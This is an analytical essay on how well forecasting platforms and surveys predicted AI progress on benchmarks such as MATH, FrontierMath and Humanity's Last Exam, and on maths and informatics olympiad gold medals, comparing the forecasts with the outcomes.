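Steinhardt also compared these forecasts with the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. It had 169 participants, roughly half of them superforecasters and half specialists in subjects such as AI, nuclear weapons and pandemics.

*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes how the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament worked. Participants first forecast alone, then discussed the questions in separate groups of superforecasters and specialists. Finally, the organisers merged groups of superforecasters with groups of specialists, who debated again and submitted new forecasts. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the incentives rewarded accurate forecasts and written arguments that made other people's forecasts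 more accurate.

The typical participant submitted their first forecasts in July, soon after Minerva appeared, and the superforecasters seem to have missed the news. Their 95th percentile for the best MATH score in 2024 was 55%, less than five points above the existing record. The AI specialists' first forecasts were much higher, perhaps only because they had heard about Minerva. By the final stage, in October, the superforecasters had raised their forecasts considerably, and at least one participant cited the Hypermind miss as a warning against underestimating progress.

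The XPT covered 2024 and 2030 but not 2023, so Steinhardt had no results to score it against. In place of actual results, he used Metaculus's forecast for 2024 as it stood in August 2023. That forecast gave a 50% chance that the MMLU result would exceed the superforecasters' 95th percentile, and a 30% chance that it would exceed the specialists'. This was reasonable as a provisional check, but it scored the other forecasts against Metaculus's, which was also in the ranking. Steinhardt ranked Metaculus and himself ahead of the XPT specialists, followed by the superforecasters and then Hypermind, but real results were needed to confirm that order.

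In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute published *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, which covered 38 questions that had resolved. According to the institute's summary, domain experts had given the MATH result a probability of 21.4% and the MMLU result 25%. Superforecasters had given them 9.3% and 7.2%. Both groups had given even lower probabilities to an AI winning olympiad gold by 2025.

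These seem most likely to be the chances of a score at least as high as the actual one. If so, the results were at about the 79th and 75th percentiles of the experts' forecasts, and a well-calibrated forecaster would often underestimate by that much. For the superforecasters, they were at about the 91st and 93rd percentiles, which is harder to attribute to luck, even considering that the same new models raised both scores.

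The two groups were about equally accurate across all 38 questions, which covered subjects from climate technology to nuclear weapons. The superforecasters' disadvantage therefore seems to have been specific to AI.

The institute's figures support Steinhardt's ranking of the two XPT groups but do not include Metaculus. Metaculus's July 2022 median forecast for MATH in 2024 was 83%, slightly higher than the XPT specialists' 80%. If the result was 91.1%, Metaculus came closer, even though the XPT's final forecasts could draw on three more months of information.

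### The question that opened before Minerva

Barnett's Metaculus question about the best MATH score by 2025 opened in December 2021, six months before Minerva, and resolved at 94.8%. The community's forecasts from before June 2022 would be the best test of whether Metaculus users avoided Hypermind's mistake, but no published source appears to record them.

The time-averaged score of 55.3 that Metaculus gave the community offers a hint. Its scores for numeric questions are 50 times the natural logarithm of the ratio between the forecast's density at the true answer and a flat forecast's, so the typical ratio was

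e^(55.3/50) ≈ 3

When the question closed, the community put a quarter of its probability between 92.87% and 95.05%. If the question's range ran from 0 to 100%, that is about 11 times as much as an even spread would put there. So for much of the three years, the community's forecast must have been lower or much wider than its final one.

The July 2022 questions, asked just after Minerva, had medians of 83% for June 2024 and 88% for June 2025. The community therefore presumably expected about 85% or 86% at the start of 2025, roughly nine points below the result. Hypermind's 2021 forecasts imply a little over 40% for the same date. The two forecasts probably differ mostly because forecasters in July 2022 had seen Minerva and those in 2021 had not.

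### Learning or shorter spans

Hypermind did badly on its forecasts for June 2022 and Metaculus did well on its forecasts for June 2023, but how far ahead they were forecasting does not explain the difference. Hypermind's users forecast nine to eleven months ahead, and the Metaculus forecasts that Steinhardt recorded were made eleven and a half months ahead.

Metaculus users may have had an easier task, though. The MATH record rose by 43 points in the period that Hypermind's forecasters got wrong, and by only 19 in the following year. Metaculus users expected the record to rise about 24 points above Minerva's score, which would have been far too low if progress had been as fast as the year before.

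Hypermind's crowd is a useful comparison because it faced the same easier year. In 2021 it had expected MATH scores to rise by about eight points between June 2022 and June 2023. After Minerva it expected about 14, so it had learned something, but on MMLU it repeated its mistake. Metaculus users learned more from the same news, perhaps because they knew more about AI, had better software, or took the warning in the question more seriously.

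It is less clear that Metaculus forecasters had learned from a mistake of their own, because there is no record of them making the same forecast before Minerva. Their two-year and three-year forecasts for MATH were still too low after the warning. By August 2023 they had raised their median for June 2024 from 83% to 88.9%, about two points below the probable result. Most of the remaining error disappeared once they were forecasting less than a year ahead and had a new record to start from.

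## Gold medals at the mathematics and informatics olympiads

OpenAI researcher Alexander Wei, quoted in *OpenAI Claims IMO Gold Medal*, estimates that top human competitors need about a minute for a problem from the MATH benchmark and about 100 minutes for one from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO).

The IMO is the best-known mathematics contest for school students. According to Quanta Magazine, contestants get three problems on each of two days and have four and a half hours each day to solve them. Each problem is worth up to seven points, so a perfect score is 42. Contestants must write proofs, and they lose points for gaps in the argument even if the final answer is right. The organisers set the gold threshold after marking so that roughly one contestant in twelve wins gold. It was 35 points in 2025 and 29 in 2026.

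### The open-source condition

Metaculus' *When will an open-source AI win a Gold Medal* (2021) opened on 8 March 2021. Surviving copies of the page and quotations from it give these forecasts:

| Date of forecast | Median (interquartile range) | Forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 2039 | – |
| October 2024 | July 2026 (March 2025 to October 2028) | 281 |
| Undated, probably late 2024 or early 2025 | 7 April 2026 (4 February 2025 to 28 March 2028) | 284 |
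| Early July 2025 | 21 June 2026 | – |
| After the July 2025 olympiad | 15 August 2026 | 296 |
| November 2025 | 28 August 2026 (15 July 2025 to 16 March 2028) | 297 |

The only record of the 2021 median is an online argument in which someone quoted it, along with a chance of about 8% that the event would happen by 2025. Over the next three years, the median date shifted to about 13 years earlier. By October 2024, forecasters had seen Google's AlphaProof system solve four of the six problems on the 2024 exam, which was enough for a silver medal.

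A median date of April or June is a little odd, because the IMO takes place once a year, in July. Metaculus forecasters draw smooth curves, so such a date mostly reflects probability split between one summer's contest and the next.

The title specifies an open-source AI, one that anybody can download and run. The system also has to take the most recent IMO paper, because older ones may be in its training data. The criteria resemble those of the IMO Grand Challenge, a project that Daniel Selsam of Microsoft Research and others founded to build a gold-winning AI. The challenge required developers to release the system before the first day of the contest.

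### What happened in July 2025

On 19 July 2025 OpenAI announced that an experimental language model had solved five of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). The model worked in two sessions of four and a half hours, without internet or other tools, and wrote its proofs in ordinary language. Google DeepMind announced the same result on 21 July. According to *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*, the IMO's president confirmed DeepMind's score of 35 points, exactly the gold threshold. The Express Tribune's *Google, OpenAI earn gold at high school maths contest* (2025) reported that no AI system had reached the threshold before.

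Neither company had released its model, so the Metaculus question stayed open. The median forecast then shifted from 21 June to 15 August 2026. This was reasonable, since the 2025 contest had passed without an open-source winner and the next one was a year away.

In December 2024, the median forecast on Metaculus' *When will a publicly-available LLM achieve gold on the International Math Olympiad?* was November 2025, with an interquartile range from June 2025 to August 2026. By November 2025, two large language models (LLMs) had reached gold, but neither was available to the public, and the median had moved to 24 July 2026. The later date could be misread as a sign that the gold medals had made forecasters more pessimistic about AI.

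The November 2025 forecast on the open-source question had a lower quartile of 15 July 2025, the first day of that year's contest, so a quarter of the probability was on dates that had already passed. Some forecasters may have expected the administrators to backdate a resolution. More likely, many of the 297 had not updated their predictions.

### Which system met the criteria

DeepSeekMath-V2, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, was the first strong candidate. DeepSeek released it for download in late November 2025 and reported that it had solved five problems on the 2025 IMO paper, which was still the most recent. But the release came four months after the contest, so the model doesn't qualify if it had to be public before the contest.

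Several systems reached gold level on the 2026 maths olympiad paper. The highest score announced at the time came from RedNote, a Chinese social media company, whose dots-note-3.0 model scored 42 out of 42, according to *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* (Chen, 2026). RedNote had only promised to open-source the model "in the near future", so it was not open when the contest ended on 20 July.

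A better candidate is a version of Nemotron, a family of open models from the chipmaker NVIDIA. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) reports that the system officially entered the 2026 olympiad and scored 30 points, one above the threshold. It earned all 30 within the contest's time limit, and official IMO graders marked its proofs. Only the release date remains in doubt. The report came out in September, and if NVIDIA released the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) at the same time, they were two months late under the strict rule.

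Researchers also tested open models on the 2026 exam after the competition. In *AutoFyn Technical Report* (2026), the Chinese model GLM 5.2 scored 32.0 points with help from software that organised its work, compared with 20.7 in its developer's own coding tool. *Humanize Olympiad Agents* (2026) reports full marks for Kimi K3, another Chinese model, with similar help.

These scores are unofficial, and official graders might have marked the same work differently. Two AI evaluations of the Nemotron entry credited its proofs of Problems 3 and 6, but the official graders gave those proofs one point each. GLM 5.2 was only three points above the threshold, so a small difference in marking could change the medal, even though AutoFyn's graders used a strict standard and three former IMO medallists reviewed the results.

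It is unclear whether Metaculus has accepted any of these results or what date it would use. The Nemotron entry has the strongest claim, and accepting it would put the resolution in July 2026. If the administrators require a release before the contest, they may have to choose between accepting the later tests of other open models and waiting for the 2027 olympiad.

### Headline or criteria

The choice of event matters less for the October 2024 forecast than one might expect. The forecast's quartiles give a rough outcome percentile for each possible answer, with a high percentile meaning faster progress than forecast.

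| Event counted | Date | Outcome percentile |
|---|---|---|
| First gold by any AI | July 2025 | about 68 |
| DeepSeekMath-V2 on the 2025 paper | November 2025 | about 62 |
| Nemotron at the 2026 olympiad | July 2026 | about 50 |
| No qualifying system before the 2027 olympiad | July 2027 or later | 39 or lower |

Even the date of the first gold by any AI falls inside the interquartile range. Under the question's actual criteria, the most likely answer is close to the median, and the forecasters did very well. Someone who scored the forecast by the question's headline would say that AI won gold a year sooner than Metaculus expected.

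The headline comparison is unfair to the forecasters, though, because they were predicting the first win by an open-source system. Many presumably allowed extra time in case the best laboratories kept their models private, but nobody recorded how much earlier their forecasts would have been without the open-source condition.

The extra delay also depends heavily on when the contest is held. DeepSeek's open model followed the closed ones by about four months, but a four-month lag can become a twelve-month one when the contest is held only once a year.

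The 2021 forecast looks bad on either reading. If forecasters gave about an 8% chance to an open-source gold by 2025, they gave roughly a 92% chance to it coming later than the first gold by any AI did. For an open-source gold in July 2026, the chance they gave to a later date would be only slightly lower. The median of 2039 was about 13 years too late.

### The informatics question

The International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI) is the equivalent contest for programming. On each of two days, contestants have five hours to try to solve three problems, and about one in twelve contestants wins gold. qumeric (2022) asked Metaculus users when an AI would win gold at the IOI, in *When will an AI win a Gold Medal in the International Olympiad*. The question opened on 13 September 2022, attracted 41 forecasters and had no open-source condition.

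The question resolved on 3 February 2025. The community's median was 28 November 2025, with an interquartile range from 1 March 2025 to 17 December 2026. It resolved almost ten months before the median and four weeks before the 25th percentile, so the outcome percentile is above 75.

The trigger that February was a paper by OpenAI researchers, *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025), rather than a new olympiad. The paper tested the company's o3 model on the problems from the 2024 contest. The model scored 395.64 out of 600, above the roughly 360 required for gold. It generated 1,000 solutions to each problem and submitted at most 50 of them, the limit for human contestants.

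An earlier OpenAI system, o1-ioi, had competed in the 2024 contest and scored 213. With 10,000 submissions allowed, it scored 362.14, just enough for gold. OpenAI published those figures in September 2024, so forecasters knew several months before the question resolved that a system could find gold-level solutions but could not yet pick them out within the contest's submission limit.

The resolution was somewhat generous. Manifold, another forecasting site, copied the Metaculus rules for its market *Will an AI win a gold medal on the IOI*. Under those rules, the system had to take the most recent contest, and its developers were not supposed to use data uploaded after that contest. The 2024 problems were still the most recent, but the OpenAI paper says this version of o3 had "additional fresher training data". Outsiders could not easily check whether any of it postdated the contest.

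A stricter administrator could have waited for the 2025 contest, for which OpenAI announced a gold-level score in August. That date would be at about the 60th outcome percentile, which is ordinary for a good forecast. The apparent underestimate therefore depends partly on the administrators' decision to accept a test on old problems.

Requiring an open-source model would also have delayed the answer. In October 2025, *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models* (Samadi, Ficek and colleagues) reported the first gold-level IOI result by an open-weight model, using OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b on that year's problems. This was eight months after the o3 paper but before the community's median forecast.

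Date questions that have already resolved tend to be those whose milestones came early, so it would be a mistake to count the IOI result as evidence that forecasters underestimated AI progress while leaving out the IMO question because its status is uncertain.

### Christiano, Yudkowsky and the other forecasts

In 2021, Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two researchers who work on the risks of advanced AI, had an argument in which somebody quoted the Metaculus median. Christiano generally expected AI to improve fairly smoothly, while Yudkowsky thought sudden jumps were more likely. They looked for an event to which they would assign different probabilities and settled on an AI winning IMO gold.

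*IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022) records Christiano's and Yudkowsky's forecasts for the International Mathematical Olympiad. Christiano gave an 8% chance that an AI built before the contest would win gold in at least one year from 2022 to 2025, and a 4% chance that one would solve the hardest problem on one of those exams. Yudkowsky gave at least a 16% chance of gold, without requiring the system to be open source.

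Christiano and Yudkowsky both thought gold was unlikely, so the outcome could not favour either of them by much. Christiano measured the advantage in bits, using the base-2 logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities they had given to what happened. He took Yudkowsky's probability of gold as exactly 16%.

If an AI won gold: log₂(0.16 / 0.08) = 1 bit to Yudkowsky

If none did: log₂(0.92 / 0.84) ≈ 0.13 bits to Christiano

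One bit would double Yudkowsky's weight relative to Christiano's in a combined forecast. Christiano cautioned that neither of them had thought about the question for long and that a smaller adjustment would also be reasonable.

Other forecasters had given probabilities for the same event. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that superforecasters in its 2022 tournament, the XPT, gave IMO gold by 2025 a 2.3% chance and domain experts gave it 8.6%. Traders on Manifold, a prediction market that uses play money, gave it a much higher chance.

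| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Chance of gold by 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus community (open-source systems only) | November 2021 | about 8% |
| Christiano | February 2022 | 8% |
| Yudkowsky | February 2022 | at least 16% |
| Manifold traders | early 2022 | 40% to 58% |
| XPT superforecasters | 2022 | 2.3% |
| XPT domain experts | 2022 | 8.6% |
| Manifold traders | spring 2025 | 82% |
| Manifold traders | about 12 July 2025 | 45% |

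Manifold's early price may reflect less foresight than it appears to. One trader who pushed it down from 58% to 40% called the trade a bargain but complained that it would tie up money for years. Few people bother to correct a price when the profit takes that long to arrive, so a new market's price can stay far from what its users believe.

The fall from 82% to 45% shortly before the contest is harder to explain. On Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, Christiano set out detailed terms for the bet. The developers had to choose their system before seeing the problems, and it had to finish within the contest's time limit. Some traders had assumed that any attempt on the 2025 paper before the end of the year would count, so the clarification could have lowered the price. Traders were also unsure how well an AI would do in the contest. On Manifold's *Will an AI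 win a gold medal on International Math Olympiad*, which had stricter rules from the start, the price was 77% in the spring of 2025 and 52% in another copy of the page from before the event.

The first market jumped to 93% after OpenAI's announcement and resolved "yes" once Christiano had conceded. A week before the contest, traders who followed the subject closely had thought gold was about as likely as not. The large errors were in the forecasts made three or four years earlier.

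On the Manifold page, Christiano later explained his mistake. In 2021 he first thought gold by 2025 was out of the question, but he raised his estimate within a week after reading old papers and checking the medal thresholds. He still thought AI progress in mathematics since then had been near the 90th percentile of what he had expected. He had also expected any early gold to come in a year with a low threshold and from a traditional theorem prover, a program that works in formal logic. Instead, general-purpose language models won gold in a year when the threshold was 35.

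His forecast about the hardest problem did better. By his rule, the hardest on the 2025 paper was Problem 6, which neither OpenAI's system nor Google's solved.

If forecasters give an event an 8% chance and it happens, that alone is weak evidence against them. The XPT result is stronger evidence because the same superforecasters had also given the MATH and MMLU results less than a 10% chance. However, all three forecasts could have gone wrong for the same reason, which is that they did not expect language models to become good at reasoning so soon.

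### How much a gold medal reveals

Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that people learned little about AI's new capabilities from the gold medals. The argument relies on difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, a coach of the US team, who rates the easiest problems 5 and the ones he calls "brutal" 50.

| Problem, 2025 | Subject | Difficulty | Solved by OpenAI and Google |
|---|---|---|---|
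| 1 | Combinatorics and geometry | 5 | Yes |
| 2 | Geometry | 20 | Yes |
| 3 | Number theory | 25 | Yes |
| 4 | Number theory | 15 | Yes |
| 5 | Algebra | 15 | Yes |
| 6 | Combinatorics | 50 | No |

An IMO paper usually has two easy problems, two medium ones and two hard ones. The 2025 paper had only one hard problem, and it was exceptionally hard. Since 2000, only one other paper has had five problems rated 25 or below. A system could therefore win gold without solving anything hard, and a system considerably better than the winners might still have scored the same 35 points.

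AI systems had already solved problems at this level. Google had announced in May that its Deep Think system had solved a problem rated 30 from the US national olympiad. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was public before the IMO, solved Problem 3 when testers gave it four attempts. The previous year, AlphaProof had solved a problem rated 40 but scored only at silver level, because it solved four problems instead of five.

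Epoch thought the systems had become more reliable. Each could submit only one proof per problem, and each produced five without a logical gap. Reliability matters a great deal when gold requires 35 points, the score for five complete solutions. If a system has an 80% chance of solving each of five problems, and the chances are independent, it solves all five only 0.8⁵ = 33% of the time. At 95% per problem, this rises to 77%. A modest improvement on problems that AI could already sometimes solve can therefore make gold more likely than silver.

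Changes in the gold threshold make medals even harder to compare. The Nemotron entry won gold in 2026 with 30 points, from four solved problems and two points of partial credit, but that score would have been five points short of gold in 2025. AlphaProof also solved four problems in 2024, for 28 points. Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities?* called medals a "fickle metric" before the 2025 contest.

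The 2026 exam separated the systems better. RedNote's model solved all six problems, as did Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in the AutoFyn tests. In those same tests, the weaker models did not solve Problem 3 in any of their eighteen runs with coding agents. A perfect score that year meant that a system could solve problems that some others at or near gold level could not.

The open-source requirement also mattered for perfect scores. In April 2026, Manifold's market *Open-Source AI model gets perfect IMO 2026 score?* was priced at 43%. RedNote's model got a perfect score but was not yet open, and Kimi K3's perfect score was not reported until October, more than two months after the market's closing date.

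The forecasts from 2021 and 2022 underestimated progress in mathematics even if Epoch's argument is right. Epoch compares the 2025 systems with those of a few months earlier, which could already solve medium-difficulty olympiad problems. Christiano and the XPT participants made their forecasts before any system could reliably do that, and most of the progress they failed to foresee had happened by the spring of 2025, before that year's olympiad.

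Christiano wrote in 2022 that an IMO gold might raise his probability of transformative AI (AI that changes the world on the scale of the industrial revolution) by 2040 from 25% to about 40%. Someone who had followed the earlier results should already have made most of that change by July 2025, so they should have changed their mind less on the day of the medal.

The IMO and IOI results are also closely related. OpenAI attributed o3's programming score to large-scale reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, and both 2025 IMO winners were general-purpose reasoning models. A forecaster who underestimated this kind of training would probably have predicted both milestones too late.

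## Harder tests set for 2025 and 2026

By the end of 2024, Metaculus users had seen AI systems score higher on the MATH benchmark than forecast and reach silver-medal level at the maths olympiad. The best models were close to full marks on the old tests, so researchers had begun writing much harder ones. Forecasts on the new tests show how people predicted AI progress once they expected it to be fast. On the two best-known tests, the early forecasts for the end of 2025 were too high.

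### FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a set of several hundred original problems that expert mathematicians wrote and vetted. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, a typical problem takes a researcher in the relevant field several hours, and the hardest take days. Each answer is something a computer can check, such as a number. OpenAI funded the test and has exclusive access to part of it.

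Metaculus' *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?* (2024) opened on 4 December 2024, when the best score was about 2%. Later that month OpenAI reported about 24% for its o3 model. An early forecast from 15 people had a median of 65.7%, with an interquartile range from 52.0% to 78.5%.

The best score in Epoch AI's evaluation at the end of 2025 was 40.7%. If the lower half of the forecast followed a normal curve, that result was at about the 11th percentile, so progress was much slower than these forecasters had expected. A user on a related Metaculus question mentioned a 49% result, but that would also have been below the lower quartile.

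The related Metaculus question, *Will an AI achieve >85% performance on the FrontierMath benchmark before 2026?*, had 293 forecasters and resolved "no". The early 15-person forecast had a quarter of its probability above 78.5%, which implied roughly a 15% chance of passing 85%, so the result should not have surprised even that optimistic group.

The 85% threshold may also have been nearly impossible to reach. One user cited a probable 10% error rate in the problems as a reason to expect "no". In June 2026 Epoch released a new version of the test that addressed errors in 42% of the problems, correcting 135 and removing 12. An error in a problem does not necessarily make the stored answer wrong, but if more than 15% of the stored answers were wrong, a system that solved every problem correctly would still have scored below 85%.

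### Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) has 2,500 questions, some with images, on more than 100 subjects. The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and a large group of contributors wrote it because models were already scoring above 90% on MMLU and similar tests. They describe the exam in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026).

Metaculus' *What will be the best score by an AI on the full* (2025) exam opened on 18 March 2025 and asked for the best score before 2026. The median fell as the year went on:

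| Date of forecast | Median (interquartile range) | Forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Spring 2025 | 64.6% (50.6% to 75.1%) | 14 |
| About July 2025 | 55.4% | 24 |
| About October 2025 | 51.9% (40.1% to 62.5%) | 54 |

High early forecasts were understandable. In February OpenAI had released Deep Research, an agent that searches the web and writes reports, and its HLE score was clearly higher than earlier ones. An investment researcher told Fortune (2025) that even this gain could later look tiny if models mastered HLE as quickly as they had earlier academic tests.

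They did not do so in 2025. The forecasting site Good Judgment Open's *What will be a model's highest score as of 18 December 2026* (2026) gives the top score on the Center for AI Safety's dashboard as 38.3% on 2 February 2026. Google's Gemini 3 Pro earned that score and was already out in 2025, so the dashboard's record was probably the same at the end of 2025. The score was at about the 10th percentile of the spring forecast and the 22nd percentile of the October one.

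Metaculus may have used a different score, though. Developers often publish one score for a model working alone and another, usually higher, for the same model with web search and a code interpreter. A score only two points above the dashboard's would fall inside the October interquartile range, but it would have to be almost 14 points higher to match the October median. Allowing search also changes what the test measures, because a model may find an answer online that it couldn't have worked out.

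The Metaculus question's title specifies the full exam, which includes images, but the dashboard lists HLE under text capabilities. A score on the text questions alone is not quite what people were forecasting.

### What fifteen forecasters can show

The early forecasts on FrontierMath and HLE came from 15 and 14 people, respectively. Recent predictions get extra weight, which reduces the effective number of forecasters. With 15 forecasters, the latest four carry just over half the weight, and the group averages out individual quirks about as well as ten equally weighted people would.

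If individual forecasters' best guesses had a standard deviation of 20 points, the median of ten guesses would typically differ from the median of a very large crowd by about eight points. Both early forecasts were about 25 points too high, which is more than chance in who took part would usually produce.

The people who answer a new question about an AI test in its first weeks are not a random sample of Metaculus users. They may be unusually enthusiastic about AI, and they all read the same news, so adding more people like them would not remove a shared bias. The median forecast for Humanity's Last Exam fell by 13 points as the number of forecasters grew from 14 to 54. That doesn't prove the newcomers had better judgment, because a forecast of the best score by a fixed date should usually fall as time passes without a large gain.

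These two questions are therefore good evidence that a few interested people overestimated progress in 2025, but weak evidence of how a larger Metaculus crowd would have done. A much larger survey outside Metaculus got a different result on FrontierMath.

### The AI Digest survey for 2025

AI Digest, a website about AI progress, asked people around the end of 2024 to predict the state of AI a year later. It recruited 421 forecasters, mostly through its newsletter and the social network X. Epoch's review describes them as fairly junior, worried about catastrophic risks from AI and inclined to expect very capable AI soon. Half expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people.

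| Measure | Score at the time | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (open-ended machine learning problems; 1 is a strong human solution) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software bugs) | 55.0%, then 71.7% with o3 | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contest tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2%, then 24% with o3 | 40% | 40.7% |
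| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

The median forecasts were almost exactly right on two of the five benchmarks, seven points too high on SWE-bench Verified, 13 points too low on OSWorld, and 20 points too low on Cybench. This is a good record for a year in which most of the scores rose sharply.

The FrontierMath forecast was less impressive than it appears. Its median of 40% pooled people who answered before o3's announcement, whose median was about 30% too low, with people who answered afterwards, whose median was about 10% too high. The o3 figure was OpenAI's own, and Epoch measured the same model at no more than about 19%, so the later group started from a figure that was somewhat too high under the standard used to resolve the question.

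Epoch's reviewer had made a larger mistake in the same direction. In May 2025 he expected the score to pass 50% comfortably and thought 75% was a reasonable forecast, because about three quarters of the problems were at undergraduate or graduate level. He later concluded that these levels were a poor guide to what AI could solve, partly because a model can sometimes guess an answer from an informal argument without properly solving the problem. He also thought he had read too much into o3's sudden jump. The early Metaculus forecasters may have made the same mistakes, but few of their reasons are on record.

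Some respondents thought the Cybench tasks were hard and did not assume the existing trend would continue. Others expected AI companies to avoid publishing high scores that would draw attention to their models' hacking abilities. This second group was predicting how companies would behave, which is similar to predicting whether anyone will bother to run an old benchmark.

OSWorld's maintainers changed most of its tasks in July 2025, and about a tenth of the tasks depend on live web pages. The scores of 24.5% at the start and 72.6% at the end therefore come from somewhat different tests.

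Revenue was the largest miss, and roughly half of it seems to have come from bad starting data. The survey gave the three companies' combined revenue as $4.7 billion, using an OpenAI figure from August 2024. By the end of that year, OpenAI and Anthropic alone were at about $6.4 billion. The median forecast was 3.4 times the survey's figure, and the same growth from the better starting point would have given

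3.4 × $6.4 billion ≈ $21.8 billion

The actual result was still 40% higher, because revenue grew almost fivefold. The respondents expected faster AI progress than most people did, but underestimated how much customers would pay for AI.

Respondents overestimated public concern about technology. The median respondent expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, but about 0.6% did.

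The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its own risk ratings in several areas. Respondents gave a 60% chance to an increase for cybersecurity, 65% for model autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear risks, and all three happened. OpenAI dropped a fourth area, persuasion, so that question had no answer. The forecasts have an average Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than forecasting 50% each time. Three related questions about a company's ratings of its own products provide little evidence, but the biological part fits Epoch's observation that forecasters had underestimated how much AI could help a beginner.

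Some respondents gave 80% intervals as well as a best guess. On the five benchmarks, 70% to 87% of these intervals contained the result, averaging 81%, so the typical respondent was about as uncertain as they should have been. On revenue, only 58% of the intervals contained the result.

Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher who finished third, had nearly the opposite record to the early MATH forecasters. She reported in Planned Obsolescence that she had overestimated scores on nearly every benchmark except FrontierMath, but had predicted revenue of only about $17 billion. For 2026 she gave about an 80% chance that AI could solve the hardest problem at that year's maths olympiad, and several systems did. She was about equally confident that AI would still be unable to write a paper from scratch that a top mathematics journal might accept, but developments that autumn made that forecast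 out of date.

In the survey, people who expected human-level machines by 2030 predicted higher benchmark scores than people who expected them later, but the two groups' forecasts were about equally accurate. The group with later dates did slightly better, but the difference could easily be chance (*p* = 0.39). A year of benchmark scores was therefore almost no help in deciding which group's long-range date to believe.

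### ARC puzzles and the 2026 indexes

ARC-AGI-2 is a set of abstract visual puzzles that are manageable for most people but were long very hard for AI systems. In 2025 its organisers ran a contest with a public leaderboard. Metaculus' *What will be the highest score for the "ARC Prize 2025" competition* (2025) had a median forecast of 24% for the top score on 31 August, with an interquartile range of 22.0% to 26.7%. Forecasting stopped on 1 August, with 124 participants.

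A similar question on Good Judgment Open resolved in November with the first-prize winner scoring between 20% and 30%. This suggests that the Metaculus median was about right, though it doesn't establish the August score. The forecast was also easy, since people could watch the leaderboard until a month before the deadline.

Metaculus also has a question, open until the end of December 2026, about the best ARC-AGI-2 score before 2027. In mid-2026, the median forecast from 755 people was 96.5%, with an interquartile range of 94.4% to 98.3%. The failure rate implied by the lower quartile (5.6%) is about three times that implied by the upper quartile (1.7%), so the forecasts differ more than the narrow range suggests.

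On Metaculus, 143 people forecast scores on several tests for *What will be the highest scores in these AI benchmarks before September 2026*. The page listed 91 for ARC-AGI-2, 87.4 for OSWorld Verified (a corrected version of OSWorld) and 81.9 for the Vals Index, which combines several evaluations. These figures are probably median forecasts from before the deadline rather than results.

Metaculus annulled the part of that question about FrontierMath's hardest tier, probably because Epoch changed the test after people had forecast scores on it. In June, Epoch corrected 12 of the tier's 50 problems and removed seven others.

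Composite indexes have this problem constantly. Metaculus asked what the highest score on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index would be on 31 August 2026, and 109 people answered. The index averages results on a changing collection of tests. On 6 August, Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 first, with a score of 63, after an update to its grading software had raised scores slightly. The top score at the end of the month was therefore probably 63 or a little more.

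Four days after the question's date, Artificial Analysis dropped a science test that models had mastered from its index and added harder tasks. If it had made the change a week earlier, the same models would probably have scored lower and the question would have had a different answer. Anyone forecasting an index like this over several years has to predict how its owners will revise it as well as how good the models will be.

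### Famous open problems

An open mathematical problem cannot become too easy to be a useful test, as a benchmark can, and it has no answer key. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for a solution to each of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. By the start of 2026, mathematicians had solved one, the Poincaré conjecture.

Two more problems were solved that autumn. In September OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. Smithsonian Magazine reported that a group of AI agents had produced the proof. On 20 November the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof, found with the company's AI, Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that independent mathematicians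 verified the proof the next day with several proof-checking programs.

Metaculus forecasters had expected to wait much longer.

| Event | Date of forecast | Median (interquartile range) | Forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Riemann hypothesis settled | about 2021 | 2067 | – |
| Riemann hypothesis settled | second half of 2025 | April 2044 (June 2030 to February 2075) | 65 |
| Riemann hypothesis settled (separate question) | November 2025 | December 2059 | 21 |
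| Riemann hypothesis settled | mid-November 2026 | 2035 | – |
| Next Millennium problem solved | November 2025 | September 2031 (October 2028 to February 2036) | 61 |

Metaculus' *Riemann Hypothesis*, an essay from about 2021, sets out the reasoning that can lead to a date like 2067. One method starts from effort. If the effort spent on the problem had grown by 2% a year since 1859, the total by 2021 was about 50 times that year's effort. Laplace's rule, which Grilo also used for his simple baseline, then implies an average wait of 50 years, and

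median date = 2021 + 50 × ln 2 ≈ 2056

The other method uses the Millennium problems as a group. One of the seven had been solved in 21 years, so the rule gives each problem a (1 + 1)/(21 × 7 + 2) = 1.3% chance per year and a median of about 2073. The community's forecast of 2067 lay between the two methods' medians.

Both calculations assume that work will continue at roughly the old rate. If AI systems did as much work in one year as would take 50 years at the 2021 rate, the first method would give a 63% chance of a solution in that year. The formula could have accounted for AI, but the essay didn't include any growth in effort after 2021.

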